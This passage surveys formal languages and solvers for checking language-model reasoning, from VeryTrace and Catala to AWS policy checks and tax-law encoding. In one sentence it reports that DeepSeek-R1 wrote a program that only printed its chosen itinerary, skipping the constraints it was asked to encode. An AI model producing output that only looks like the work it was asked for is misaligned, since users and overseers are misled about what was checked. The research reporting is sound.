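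A domain-specific language can also use types to catch mistakes before any solver runs. If the language defines "lives_with" as a relation between two people, a program can reject lives_with(charlie, 2005) because 2005 is not a person. The program will still accept lives_with(charlie, alice) even if the two don't live together, because type checking doesn't test whether a statement is true.

A domain-specific language can require every step in an argument to name its premises and its type of inference. A checker can then test the steps one at a time and report the one that failed.

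Restrictions can also guarantee that a check finishes. First-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is", is so expressive that no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises. This is one reason why Z3 sometimes fails to reach an answer. A designer can leave out the features that make this impossible, for example by allowing only fixed lists of people and properties. The checker then has finitely many situations to consider, though the number can be very large. A logic puzzle with six houses and six properties has (6!)⁶ possible solutions, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

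### One rule in five languages

The table writes Charlie's rule in five kinds of language, from the easiest to read to the hardest.

| Kind of language | Charlie's rule |
|---|---|
| Controlled natural language | If a person is under 21 and the person lives with a parent, then the person qualifies. |
| Structured record | `{"if": ["age(x) < 21", "lives_with_parent(x)"], "then": "qualifies(x)"}` |
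| Typed reasoning language | `apply_rule : Under21(x) × LivesWithParent(x) → Qualifies(x)` |
| SMT-LIB, the standard notation for SMT solvers | `(assert (forall ((x Person) (y Person)) (=> (and (< (age x) 21) (lives_with x y) (parent y x)) (qualifies x))))` |
| Lean | `axiom rule : ∀ x y, age x < 21 → livesWith x y → parent y x → qualifies x` |

A controlled natural language is a human language, such as English, restricted to a few sentence patterns with one meaning each. A structured record is a form with named fields. In a typed reasoning language, each kind of step has a fixed type of input and output. The third row, for example, describes a step that takes evidence of two facts and returns evidence of a third. SMT-LIB can express far more, and the solver searches for a proof automatically, though it may not find one. Lean can express almost any mathematics, but somebody has to write the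 proof.

Languages closer to prose usually depend on one closer to logic. In *eXa-LM*, Frydman has a language model restate a text as facts and rules in controlled English, which a program then translates into Prolog, a logic programming language. Kesseli's group compare their own language to the intermediate languages that compilers use when turning source code into machine code. Although a translation is known to exist, translating in two steps makes it easier to find a good one.

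### Readable sentences with an exact translation

Researchers have tested an intermediate language between prose and logic most directly on requirements about time. An engineer might require that whenever a car detects an obstacle, its sensor must eventually calibrate. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses this as G(q → F s), where G means "always", F means "eventually", q stands for detecting an obstacle and s for calibrating. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), a model writes "always, if q, then eventually s" instead of the formula, and a program that uses no AI converts that sentence into LTL.

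They trained a fairly small model on about 180,000 examples and tested it on requirements outside the training data. With the intermediate language, 93.7% of its outputs were well formed and 27.8% had exactly the same meaning as the reference formula. When it wrote LTL directly, the figures were 78.4% and 16.7%. The intermediate language also raised the share of well-formed outputs with the right meaning from about 21% to 30%, so the improvement was not only in grammar.

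Most of the translations were wrong either way. The exact conversion guarantees only that the formula matches the intermediate sentence, and that sentence may not match the requirement. Quansah and Bonnah also checked that each formula could be satisfied and could be violated. Of the wrong translations, 71.6% passed every check. The most common error among these was grouping the parts wrongly, such as writing "(p until q) implies r" instead of "p until (q implies r)".

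Readable languages are especially prone to this problem. The published rules for turning formulas into sentences contain no brackets, so ¬(p ∧ q) and (¬p) ∧ q both become "not p and q", although the first allows p to be true and the second does not. The software apparently uses brackets, since it repairs unbalanced ones, and it correctly recovered all 15 million formulas in a test. But a domain expert might skip over brackets that can determine the meaning of a sentence that looks like plain English.

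### Types and their limits

*Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early language of structured records. The model fills in a form in JSON, a common data format, with sections for the types of thing involved, the functions that relate them, the known facts, the rules and the statements to verify. An interpreter checks the types and passes the rest to Z3. One question was whether the high jumper Javier Sotomayor could jump over an average giraffe. The model declared the types "Person" and "Animal", entered his jump of 2.45 metres and the giraffe's height of 5.5 metres as facts, and had Z3 check whether the jump was at least as high as the giraffe. Z3 returned "unsatisfiable", which the system reported as "no".

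On 1,000 such questions, 82.4% of the programs ran after up to three attempts. The system answered "yes" to 54% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". One likely reason is that it treats "satisfiable" as "yes", so it answers "yes" whenever the facts leave a question open. Testing the negation as well would have revealed those cases.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried the system on 103 photographs of dangerous workplaces. It recognised the hazard in 81.55% of them, while the language model GPT-4 alone recognised between 99% and 100%, depending on the prompt. Every photograph showed a hazard, so a program that always answered "hazard" would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether either method distinguishes dangerous workplaces from safe ones, and it gives no sign that the formal language helped.

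Typed reasoning languages also apply types to the steps of the argument. They draw on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which shows that proofs and programs have the same structure. A proposition corresponds to a type, and a proof of "P implies Q" corresponds to a program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. Lean also uses this principle. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies a much smaller version to school arithmetic, with operations such as adding and multiplying, and units such as dollars and counts.

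One of his examples asks how many raspberries a bush has if there are 6 clusters of 20 and another 67 scattered about. The typed argument is short:

- 6 × 20 = 120 [count]
- 120 + 67 = 187 [count]

The type checker would reject steps that make no sense in any problem, such as adding dollars to raspberries. It would not catch a step that makes sense in general but is wrong for this problem. If the model added 6 and 20 instead of multiplying them, the step would pass, because both numbers are counts and counts can be added.

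Perrier sampled several arguments for each of 199 problems, discarded those that failed the type check, and took the most common answer among the rest. With the more lenient of two thresholds, 69.8% of the problems ended in a correct answer, compared with 19.6% when the model, GPT-5, gave only an answer. That baseline is weak because it involved no visible reasoning. The method's accuracy on the problems it answered is more informative. It answered 140 of the 199 and got about 139 right, so most of its failures were abstentions.

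The thresholds are also looser than the word "certificate" suggests, since even a "strictly certified" argument can contain failed steps. The lenient threshold requires a typed path from the given numbers to the answer, but only 30% of the steps have to satisfy their preconditions. The strict threshold raises that to 80%, and it lowered the share of problems solved to 54.3%.

### VeryTrace: an argument as a program

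*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a language that covers more kinds of reasoning. Its vocabulary describes the parts of an argument rather than a subject such as benefits, so it applies unchanged to competition mathematics, robot planning and family relationships.

An argument in VeryTrace works on a reasoning state, which is a list of variables and their current values, such as year = 2023. Each step takes the current state and some premises, and produces a new state and a claim:

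σₜ(typeₜ, sₜ, Pₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, φₜ₊₁)

Here σₜ is the step, sₜ the state before it, Pₜ its premises, sₜ₊₁ the state after it and φₜ₊₁ the claim. There are four types of step:

- ASSUME brings in a premise from the context of the problem.
- COMPUTE evaluates an expression and stores the result in a variable.
- DEDUCE draws a logical conclusion by a named rule. The rules are modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), conjunction, transitivity and "direct deduction", which covers everything else.
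- CONCLUDE states the final answer.

The context contains the initial facts, general assumptions and two kinds of constraint. An invariant constraint must hold in every state, while a goal constraint must hold only in the last. In robot planning, an invariant might be that the robot never enters a certain square, and a goal might be that it has reached its target.

#### A trace with an error in it

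Suppose a model considers Charlie's case and subtracts wrongly. The context might look like this:

- fact_1: Charlie was born in 2005.
- fact_2: Charlie lives with Bob, who is his parent.
- a_1: Anyone who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies.
- a_2: A person's age is at most the year minus the year of birth.
- Initial state: year = 2023, birth_year = 2005
- Invariant constraint: birth_year <= year
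- Goal constraint: The answer states whether the rule shows that Charlie qualifies.

The argument, slightly simplified, has four steps:

| Step | Type | Premises | Claim | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASSUME | fact_2 | Charlie lives with a parent. | none |
| 2 | COMPUTE | fact_1 | Charlie is at most 28. | max_age = year − birth_year, giving 28 |
| 3 | DEDUCE (direct) | step_2 | Charlie might not be under 21. | none |
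| 4 | CONCLUDE | step_1, step_3 | The rule does not show that Charlie qualifies. | none |

The verifier first confirms that every step has the required fields and refers only to facts or earlier steps. The invariant constraint also holds throughout, because 2005 is less than 2023. The verifier then evaluates the expression in step 2 itself and gets 18, but the trace has 28. It reports a wrong computation at that step, and the model revises its argument.

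No other check would have caught the error. Step 3 follows from step 2, since somebody who is at most 28 might be over 21. Step 4 follows from step 3, and the auditor in the final check is instructed to assume that all earlier claims are valid. Charlie would have lost his benefit because of one subtraction error in an otherwise sound argument.

The check on step 2 covers only the arithmetic. If the model had misread the file and computed year − 1995, the result would be 28 and the step would pass.

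#### What a program checks and what a model checks

A program can handle only some of VeryTrace's checks. A second language model, which Zhong and colleagues call the auditor, decides the rest.

| What the verifier checks | How |
|---|---|
| Required fields, and references to earlier steps | Program |
| Constraints with a formula, such as birth_year <= year | Program |
| Constraints in words | Auditor |
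| COMPUTE: does the expression give the stated result? | Program |
| ASSUME: does the assumption fit the context? | Auditor |
| DEDUCE: does the claim follow from the premises by the named rule? | Auditor |
| CONCLUDE: does the answer follow from the earlier claims? | Auditor |

The auditor handled a large share of the constraint checks. The program handled only 10.8% of them in the mathematics problems and between 36% and 43% in robot planning.

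A model first has to translate the original argument, and if the argument is flawed, the translator might adjust the problem to fit it. For example, if the argument ignores a forbidden square, the translator might leave that constraint out. VeryTrace therefore has one model extract the context from the question alone, before a translator sees the argument.

This protects against omissions better than against additions. The translator is instructed to keep the extracted context but add any assumptions that the argument mentions or relies on. If the model arguing Charlie's case assumed that uncles count as parents, the translator could add this to the context, and the auditor would have to notice that it doesn't belong.

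#### Results

The strongest model in the experiments was Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. Zhong and colleagues compared VeryTrace with two methods that use only prompts. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to test its draft and then corrects the draft. In Natural Program, it writes its argument as a series of deductions and checks each one against its premises. The figures are percentages of correct answers or successful plans.

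| Method | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Grid planning | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Natural Program | 83.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

On the AIME set, which has only 30 problems, VeryTrace solved two more than ordinary reasoning and one more than Chain-of-Verification. Those differences could easily be luck. On kinship, it did no better than Chain-of-Verification. The convincing result is in grid planning, where a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. VeryTrace succeeded in 268 of 300 trials, compared with 210 for the best alternative.

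The comparison used the same model for every method, so a stronger auditor can't explain the gain. However, the methods probably didn't use equal computation, since Zhong's team report no attempt to equalise it. VeryTrace can go through five rounds of repair, each with its own extraction, translation and audits, so some of its advantage may come from having more attempts. The comparison is even less equal for weaker models, because the strong Qwen model did the translating and auditing for them. With this help, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate in grid planning rose from 8.7% to 36.3%.

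To measure how much the mechanical checks contributed, Zhong's team replaced them all with audits by a language model. On AIME, the score fell to 83.3%, the same as without VeryTrace. In grid planning, it fell by 7 points on medium-sized grids and 5 on large ones, and rose by 1 on small ones. The planning average was still about 87%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary reasoning. So most of the improvement in planning came from something other than the mechanical checks, perhaps the structured format, the audits or the extra attempts. The experiment can't separate these.

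Extracting the context separately made a smaller difference. It raised the score by one problem on AIME and about 6 points on small grids, but lowered it slightly on kinship.

The verifier makes mistakes too. In a separate test on school mathematics with known errors, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty arguments and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. In planning, another model rated the faithfulness of the translations from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the verifier's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, so the rating would be little help in deciding which verdicts to trust.

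### Does the choice of language change the results?

Two things have to go right when a model translates a problem for a solver. The solver must be able to run the translation, and the translation must lead to the right answer. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, measure them separately:

accuracy = share of translations that run × share of those that give the right answer

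In one study, seven models translated the same logic puzzles into four general-purpose formal languages. Their average accuracy was 65.3% for first-order logic in textbook symbols, 60.4% for the same logic in the notation of the Python toolkit NLTK, 53.9% for answer set programming (ASP) and 45.8% for Pyke. ASP and Pyke are both rule-based languages.

The languages in the first two results differ only in how they look. A small program converts the textbook symbols into NLTK's notation, and the same prover then solves both. The average difference of 5 points could be chance, but one small model, DeepSeek-8B, reached 33% with the symbols and 16% with NLTK. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 did better with NLTK, at 84% against 77%. A designer therefore can't assume that a notation that suits one model will suit another.

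A solver also helped small models more than large ones. With the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 100% using first-order logic and 84% using an ordinary chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% and 99.8%, so the solver could barely improve its score on these puzzles.

Purpose-built languages have had their greatest successes on harder puzzles. Using Logic.py, Kesseli's team raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 logic puzzles from 24.9% to 91.4%. The lower figure is for the model working alone and the higher one is for the model with both the language and a solver, so the comparison can't show how much the language contributed. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) compares several languages on the same puzzles, which comes closer to measuring that contribution.

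Their own language is tiny, with one command to set up the puzzle and one for each of eight types of clue, such as "directly left of". Their solver treats a puzzle as an exact cover problem, which means choosing from a list of options so that every item is covered exactly once. Because a proper puzzle has exactly one solution, the solver can also provide feedback on the model's clues. If it finds no solution, the model has made a clue too strict, and if it finds several, the model has made one too loose. A benefits office couldn't rely on this feedback, since its rules may leave a case open.

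The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by three versions of the small model Qwen3-4B. Logic-LM is an older method that uses a general format for constraint problems.

| Method | Hybrid version | Instruction-following version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 52.7 | 66.1 | 27.5 |
| Logic-LM | 25.6 | 43.5 | not reported |
| Logic.py, with retries | 68.0 | 80.2 | 45.1 |
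| Eight clue types, first attempt | 82.6 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| Eight clue types, with retries | 84.9 | 65.7 | 10.3 |

Both purpose-built languages beat the general format in every available comparison, but neither is best for every version of the model. The thinking version's low scores probably come more from the experiment than from the languages. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each call to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and a model that thinks at length may reach that limit before it has written its translation. Logic.py spreads the work over several calls, which gives the model more room.

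The benefit also depends on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the hybrid version solved 98% on its own and 97% with the eight clue types. On the largest in this set, it solved none on its own, 41% with Logic.py and 51.5% with the eight clue types.

Experiments with everyday problems are less encouraging. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on scheduling meetings, arranging calendars, planning trips and solving logic puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, in ordinary Python or in code for Z3. Writing a program gave worse results than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task. Python gave better results than Z3 code, also in 15 of the 24, although Z3 is designed for this kind of problem.

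Most of the faulty programs contained a wrongly stated constraint, such as a meeting window that ended at 16:00 when the text gave 18:00. Neither a solver nor a type system can catch this, because both times are valid. Some Python programs left out the constraints entirely. DeepSeek-R1 planned a trip in its chain of thought and then wrote a program that just printed the itinerary. A language with no way to print an arbitrary answer would make this harder, which is one advantage of a small language over Python.

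A formal structure can even do harm if no solver uses it. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts specified facts from a text and a symbolic reasoner applies the rules to them. When the model's own judgement replaced the reasoner, the score fell by 9.7 points to 70.1%, below the 75.2% that the same model reached with a few worked examples and no formal structure. VeryTrace kept most of its advantage in planning without mechanical checks, but it still audited every step and let the model try again.

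### What a small language costs

Somebody has to design a domain-specific language, define its terms and write the program that translates it. The logic puzzles needed a separate encoding for each of the eight types of clue. NeuroNL2LTL also needed a training set of more than 200,000 requirements and five billion tokens of technical text. The effort makes most sense where many cases share the same rules, as with the languages lawyers and programmers have built for statutes and company policies.

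A new language also has the disadvantage that models have seen no examples of it in training. This is probably why Python did better than Z3 code in the scheduling tasks. *Do Large Language Models excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) similarly found that training examples written as programs carried over to other formal languages better than examples in any other format. Designers often respond to the lack of training examples by giving new meanings to a familiar notation. Logic.py looks like Python, and Proof of Thought and VeryTrace use JSON. Ganguly's team chose JSON partly because AI companies can guarantee that a model's output will fit a given JSON form.

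The hardest drawback to avoid is that a small language can't express everything. Beiser and colleagues had to leave ASP and Pyke out of their tests on FOLIO, a set of problems written partly by experts, because neither language could practically express the problems. Perrier found that only about half of his model's arguments about school arithmetic could be typed completely. A designer can add a general-purpose option, like VeryTrace's "direct deduction", so that any argument will fit. But an argument that uses this option is written in ordinary prose, and a language model has to judge it. In the kinship stories, the program handled just 0.8% of VeryTrace's constraint checks and 2.8% of its computation checks.

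## How are decisions under written rules encoded and checked?

An AI's reasons are easiest to check in areas such as benefits, tax, insurance and company policy, where written rules authorise the decisions. A claimant is entitled to a benefit because a rule grants it to people in their position, so an argument from the rule to the decision justifies it. A bank predicting whether a customer will repay a loan has no written rule from which to derive the answer.

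*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses the term "computational law" for legal texts that define a calculation and leave little to judgement, such as those on tax, family benefits, pensions and fines. Governments have long implemented such rules in ordinary software, sometimes with bad results. *Catala* cites a French military payroll system that produced a 3-cent paycheck, and a mistake by the US tax authority that left nearly a million people with the wrong Covid relief payment or none. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) describes a Michigan system that falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015.

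### A general rule and its exceptions

Statutes usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes pages later, so someone who stops reading early can get the wrong answer. Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as their example. People who sell their home pay no tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph limits the tax-free gain to $250,000. Another raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet three conditions, and a third cancels the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years.

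This pattern is awkward in plain logic. Suppose the benefits office adds a second paragraph to Charlie's rule: "A married child does not qualify." Translating each paragraph separately gives two formulas:

∀x: (Under21(x) ∧ LivesWithParent(x)) → Qualifies(x)

∀x: Married(x) → ¬Qualifies(x)

If Charlie marries at 18 and stays at Bob's, the first formula entails that he qualifies and the second entails that he doesn't. The premises contradict each other, so a solver can "prove" anything from them. If the file doesn't mention marriage, the first formula still entails that Charlie qualifies, and the second then entails that he is unmarried, so the solver deduces his marital status from a benefit rule.

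The usual repair is to write the exception into the general rule:

∀x: (Under21(x) ∧ LivesWithParent(x) ∧ ¬Married(x)) → Qualifies(x)

The contradiction is gone, and any proof that Charlie qualifies must include the premise that he is unmarried, as it should. But the formula no longer matches the first paragraph of the rule, and someone has to edit it every time the legislature adds an exception.

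Catala, the language that Merigoux's team designed for statutes, keeps the paragraphs separate. The programmer copies each paragraph of the law into the file and writes the code for it underneath, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Slightly simplified, the code for Charlie's rule would be:

```
rule qualifies under condition
  age < 21 and lives_with_parent
consequence fulfilled

exception rule qualifies under condition
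  married
consequence not fulfilled
```

The word "exception" gives the second rule priority over the first. Catala's designers took this idea from default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless something overrides it. They write a default as ⟨exceptions | condition :- result⟩ and evaluate it as follows:

1. If exactly one exception applies, its result stands.
2. If no exception applies and the condition holds, the general result stands.
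3. If no exception applies and the condition fails, this rule gives no result.
4. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

One exception applies to married Charlie, so he doesn't qualify. Suppose a third paragraph grants the benefit to children with a disability at any age, and the programmer enters it as another exception. Both exceptions then apply to a married child with a disability, and the program stops. The text doesn't settle which paragraph prevails, so the programmer has to ask a lawyer, who may find that the legislature never considered the case. Merigoux and colleagues treat such a conflict as a sign of either a programming error or a serious flaw in the law.

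The conflict appears only when somebody runs a case that triggers it. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that automatically searches for test cases by running a Catala program and using a solver to find inputs that would make the program follow a different execution path. The tool generated hundreds of thousands of distinct cases for encodings of real French and US laws in less than seven hours of computing time.

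Catala also differs from an SMT solver in treating a condition as false unless some rule makes it true. An applicant who lives alone therefore doesn't qualify, whereas a solver would leave her case open. This suits legal practice, but it assumes that the encoded rules cover every way to qualify. If another statute would entitle her and nobody has encoded it, the program will wrongly refuse her.

Merigoux's team used a proof assistant to prove that the central steps of Catala's compiler preserve the meaning of the code. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the statute into code, which they recommend a programmer and a legal expert do together. Their encoding of French family benefits exposed a bug in existing software. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), the bug was a rule missing from OpenFisca, an open-source benefits calculator.

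### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Few companies will hire a programmer and a lawyer to encode a staff handbook. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Language models do most of the encoding. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the process with an example about parental leave.

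The company uploads its document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. Each variable has a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list. Here the variables are isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave, and the rule for SMT solvers is:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

An employee writes that she has worked full-time for 18 months and asks a chatbot whether she can take leave. It says yes. Several language models independently translate the exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim that she is eligible. A solver then tests the claim against the leave rule.

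Each variable also has a description in ordinary language, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of tenureMonths is just "how long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "two years" into 24 months, so a better description includes an instruction to convert years to months.

The service can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
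| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about what the text means |
| No translations | Some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The input exceeds what the service can process |

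The first four are the possible results of running the refutation test twice. With "satisfiable", the service also supplies one situation in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. In an example from the research paper on the service, a senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The discounted price with tax is $35.75, but visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents each and count for a dollar. Using credits reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to about $35.34. The solver found this option, but two Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

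A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass. The service reports any text it couldn't translate but never blocks an answer by itself, so the company using it must decide how to act on those reports.

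### What "99%" measures

Amazon has advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the service. The research behind it also has a figure above 99%, but this isn't the share of answers that the service judges correctly. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported "soundness" of more than 99% in the first version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version by An, Bayless and colleagues defines the term:

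soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

They tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, and counted a "valid" verdict as an approval.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

The service made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A program that never approved anything would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was 14.9%. The service withheld approval in 89% of decisions. The published counts combine answers it found invalid with those it couldn't translate or decide, so they don't show how many received no verdict.

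AWS prefers soundness because its customers want to know how often a chatbot with thousands of conversations a day will have a wrong answer approved. An employee who has just received an approved answer instead wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Here 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about 1 in 18. When An's team had three language models judge the answers directly and approved only those on which all three agreed, 30 of the 396 approved answers were wrong, or about 1 in 13. The solver-based service therefore makes far fewer wrong approvals mainly because it approves far fewer answers.

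Much of this caution comes from requiring all three translations to agree. With a single translation, the service approved 317 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones. Requiring agreement prevented 17 of the incorrect approvals but also withheld 148 correct answers. That may suit an insurer, provided somebody can handle the withheld answers.

The company can also have the chatbot revise its answer using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the increase came from "satisfiable" answers, which the chatbot could revise by adding the missing condition.

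### Repairing the policy

In the main test, nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules. An and colleagues used an airline's refund policy to study the effect of human correction, and found the married-child problem there. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers the airline denied boarding. The language model had translated both as unconditional rules, so the system labeled any question about a passenger denied boarding "impossible". The label at least showed the reviewers which two rules conflicted.

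Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one, so no translator can settle that from the text.

After several hours of correction, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect answers, down from two. The test was small, and the reviewers had seen some of the questions while revising the rules.

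AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced two tools in June that automate part of this work. With the first, a company supplies test questions and the verdicts it expects, and the system works out how to change the policy so that the policy passes the tests. The second rewrites variable descriptions and types to make ambiguous translations less common. The first tool needs careful use because it will also fit the policy to a test whose expected verdict is wrong. A company can tell whether the policy has improved only by testing it on questions that the tool wasn't given.

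In *VERAFI*, AWS researchers Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) put the generated accounting and regulatory rules into a financial assistant's instructions, which raised its share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%. No solver tested the answers against the rules, so the gain doesn't show that any particular answer complies with them.

### Testing official explanations in California

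Sunny applies a solver to reasons that a government has already given. When a county refuses, cuts or ends a household's benefits under CalFresh, California's version of the main US food-assistance programme, it has to send a notice explaining the legal basis. The notice is often the only account of the decision that the household can see, whether a person or a program made it.

Sunny's method has four steps:

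1. Divide the state's policy manual into clauses and extract a fixed vocabulary of legal concepts, such as gross income and county residency.
2. Have a language model translate each clause into a rule for Z3, using only that vocabulary.
3. Translate the explanation in the notice in the same way.
4. Have Z3 test whether the explanation, the facts of the case and the relevant rules can all be true together. If they can't, Z3 identifies the rules involved in the conflict.

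Suppose a notice tells a household that its income is too high and that it hasn't proved where it lives. If its income is actually below the limit, Z3 reports a conflict with the income rule. The refusal might still stand because of the missing proof, but the household knows which reason to contest.

Sunny took real cases from public records of appeal hearings, which contain the household's circumstances, the county's explanation and the judge's ruling. He reports that the method could detect explanations that conflicted with the law and show which rules they violated.

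He also measured how reliably models translate the manual by having each one translate three provisions 30 times. The provisions covered income, residency, and households with elderly or disabled members. With minimal instructions, OpenAI's o1 produced a usable and faithful rule in 7 of 90 attempts. With a template that specified the logical form and the permitted vocabulary, it did so in 85 of 90.

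A template can still produce the wrong rule. One clause of the manual defines a household as a resident of a county if it lives and applies there, but the rule in Sunny's worked example concludes that such a household is eligible for benefits. The likely cause is the prompt, which told the model to express the eligibility conclusion as "Applicant_Eligible", even though this clause only defines a term. A wealthy household that lives and applies in the right county is eligible under this rule but ineligible under the income rule, so the two formal rules contradict each other.

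The solver's test also can't show that the rules require a refusal. Sunny treats an explanation as legally valid if it can be true together with the facts and the rules, a result AWS would call "satisfiable". This shows only that the refusal doesn't conflict with the rules. Even that check can be incomplete, because Z3 receives only the rules that share vocabulary with the explanation. If a notice mentions only income, the method could miss a separate rule that entitles the household because one member is over 60.

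### Can language models encode tax law?

Tax has been a popular subject for translation experiments because every case has a correct amount. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 cases from SARA, the collection on which VeriCoT could verify only about 15% of arguments. A model either calculated the tax itself or wrote a program in the logic language Prolog to do so. In some experiments it translated both the law and the case. In others it received human translations of the law and of similar cases, and translated only the new case.

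They also estimated what the system's mistakes would cost. Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid. Understating it substantially costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Giving no answer costs $270, the average that Americans spend on filing.

| Method | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax | GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
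| Model translates law and case | GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| Model translates law and case | o3 | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| Model translates only the case | GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| Model translates only the case | GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| Same, accepted only if a direct calculation agrees | GPT-4.1 | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 made almost the same number of mistakes when they translated only the case, but GPT-4.1's mistakes cost far more. In both rows, the five unanswered cases account for $13.50 of the average. The rest implies that GPT-5's nine wrong answers cost about $230 in total and GPT-4.1's eight about $23,400. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain, since a few large errors can dominate a sample of 100 cases, but the gap shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure here. The method in the last row makes no mistakes but still costs nine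 times as much as the best method, because an expert would have to handle more than half the cases.

The table leaves out the cost of running the models, which was less than $1 per question, and the much larger cost of having people translate the law. The statutes were also easier than real ones because SARA's creators had edited them to remove ambiguity.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had newer models translate the rules without a human version to start from. They chose US tax forms and their official instructions, which are more concrete than statutes. The models write a small Lean function for each line that a taxpayer has to calculate. The system runs the program on sample returns, compares every line with the correct value, and has the model rewrite the functions that are wrong. The finished program covers 26 federal and state forms in more than 10,000 lines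 of code. For comparison, Direct File, a US government system for filing tax returns, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

Han's team then tested the programs on returns prepared by professional accountants and not used in the repairs. The table gives the percentage of 2025 returns with every line correct.

| Model | No program, with web search | One translation | Model repairs the whole program | Model repairs individual lines |
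|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |

GPT-6 did almost as well without the repairs, and the Claude models did better when they could revise the whole program than when the system confined them to particular lines. Every model with figures for both methods did better with a repaired program than by calculating each return directly. The size of that advantage is less certain, because the percentages in the first column are multiples of 2 and the others are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the methods were tested on different numbers of returns.

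A perfect score on these returns also leaves some of the program untested. The returns used nearly every line of the forms but only about 73% of the program's branches (the alternatives in an "if … then … else"). The other branches probably handle many of the unusual situations in which taxpayers most need help.

To check inputs beyond the test returns, Han and colleagues used an AI agent to write proofs comparing 50 functions by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. The agent proved 43 pairs equivalent for all inputs. For each of the other seven, it found an input on which the two versions gave different results. Opus had made the error in six of these pairs. In one, it had left out a colon when looking up a spouse's date of birth, so spouses over 65 never received their exemption. In the seventh pair, the reference version was wrong because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead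 of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

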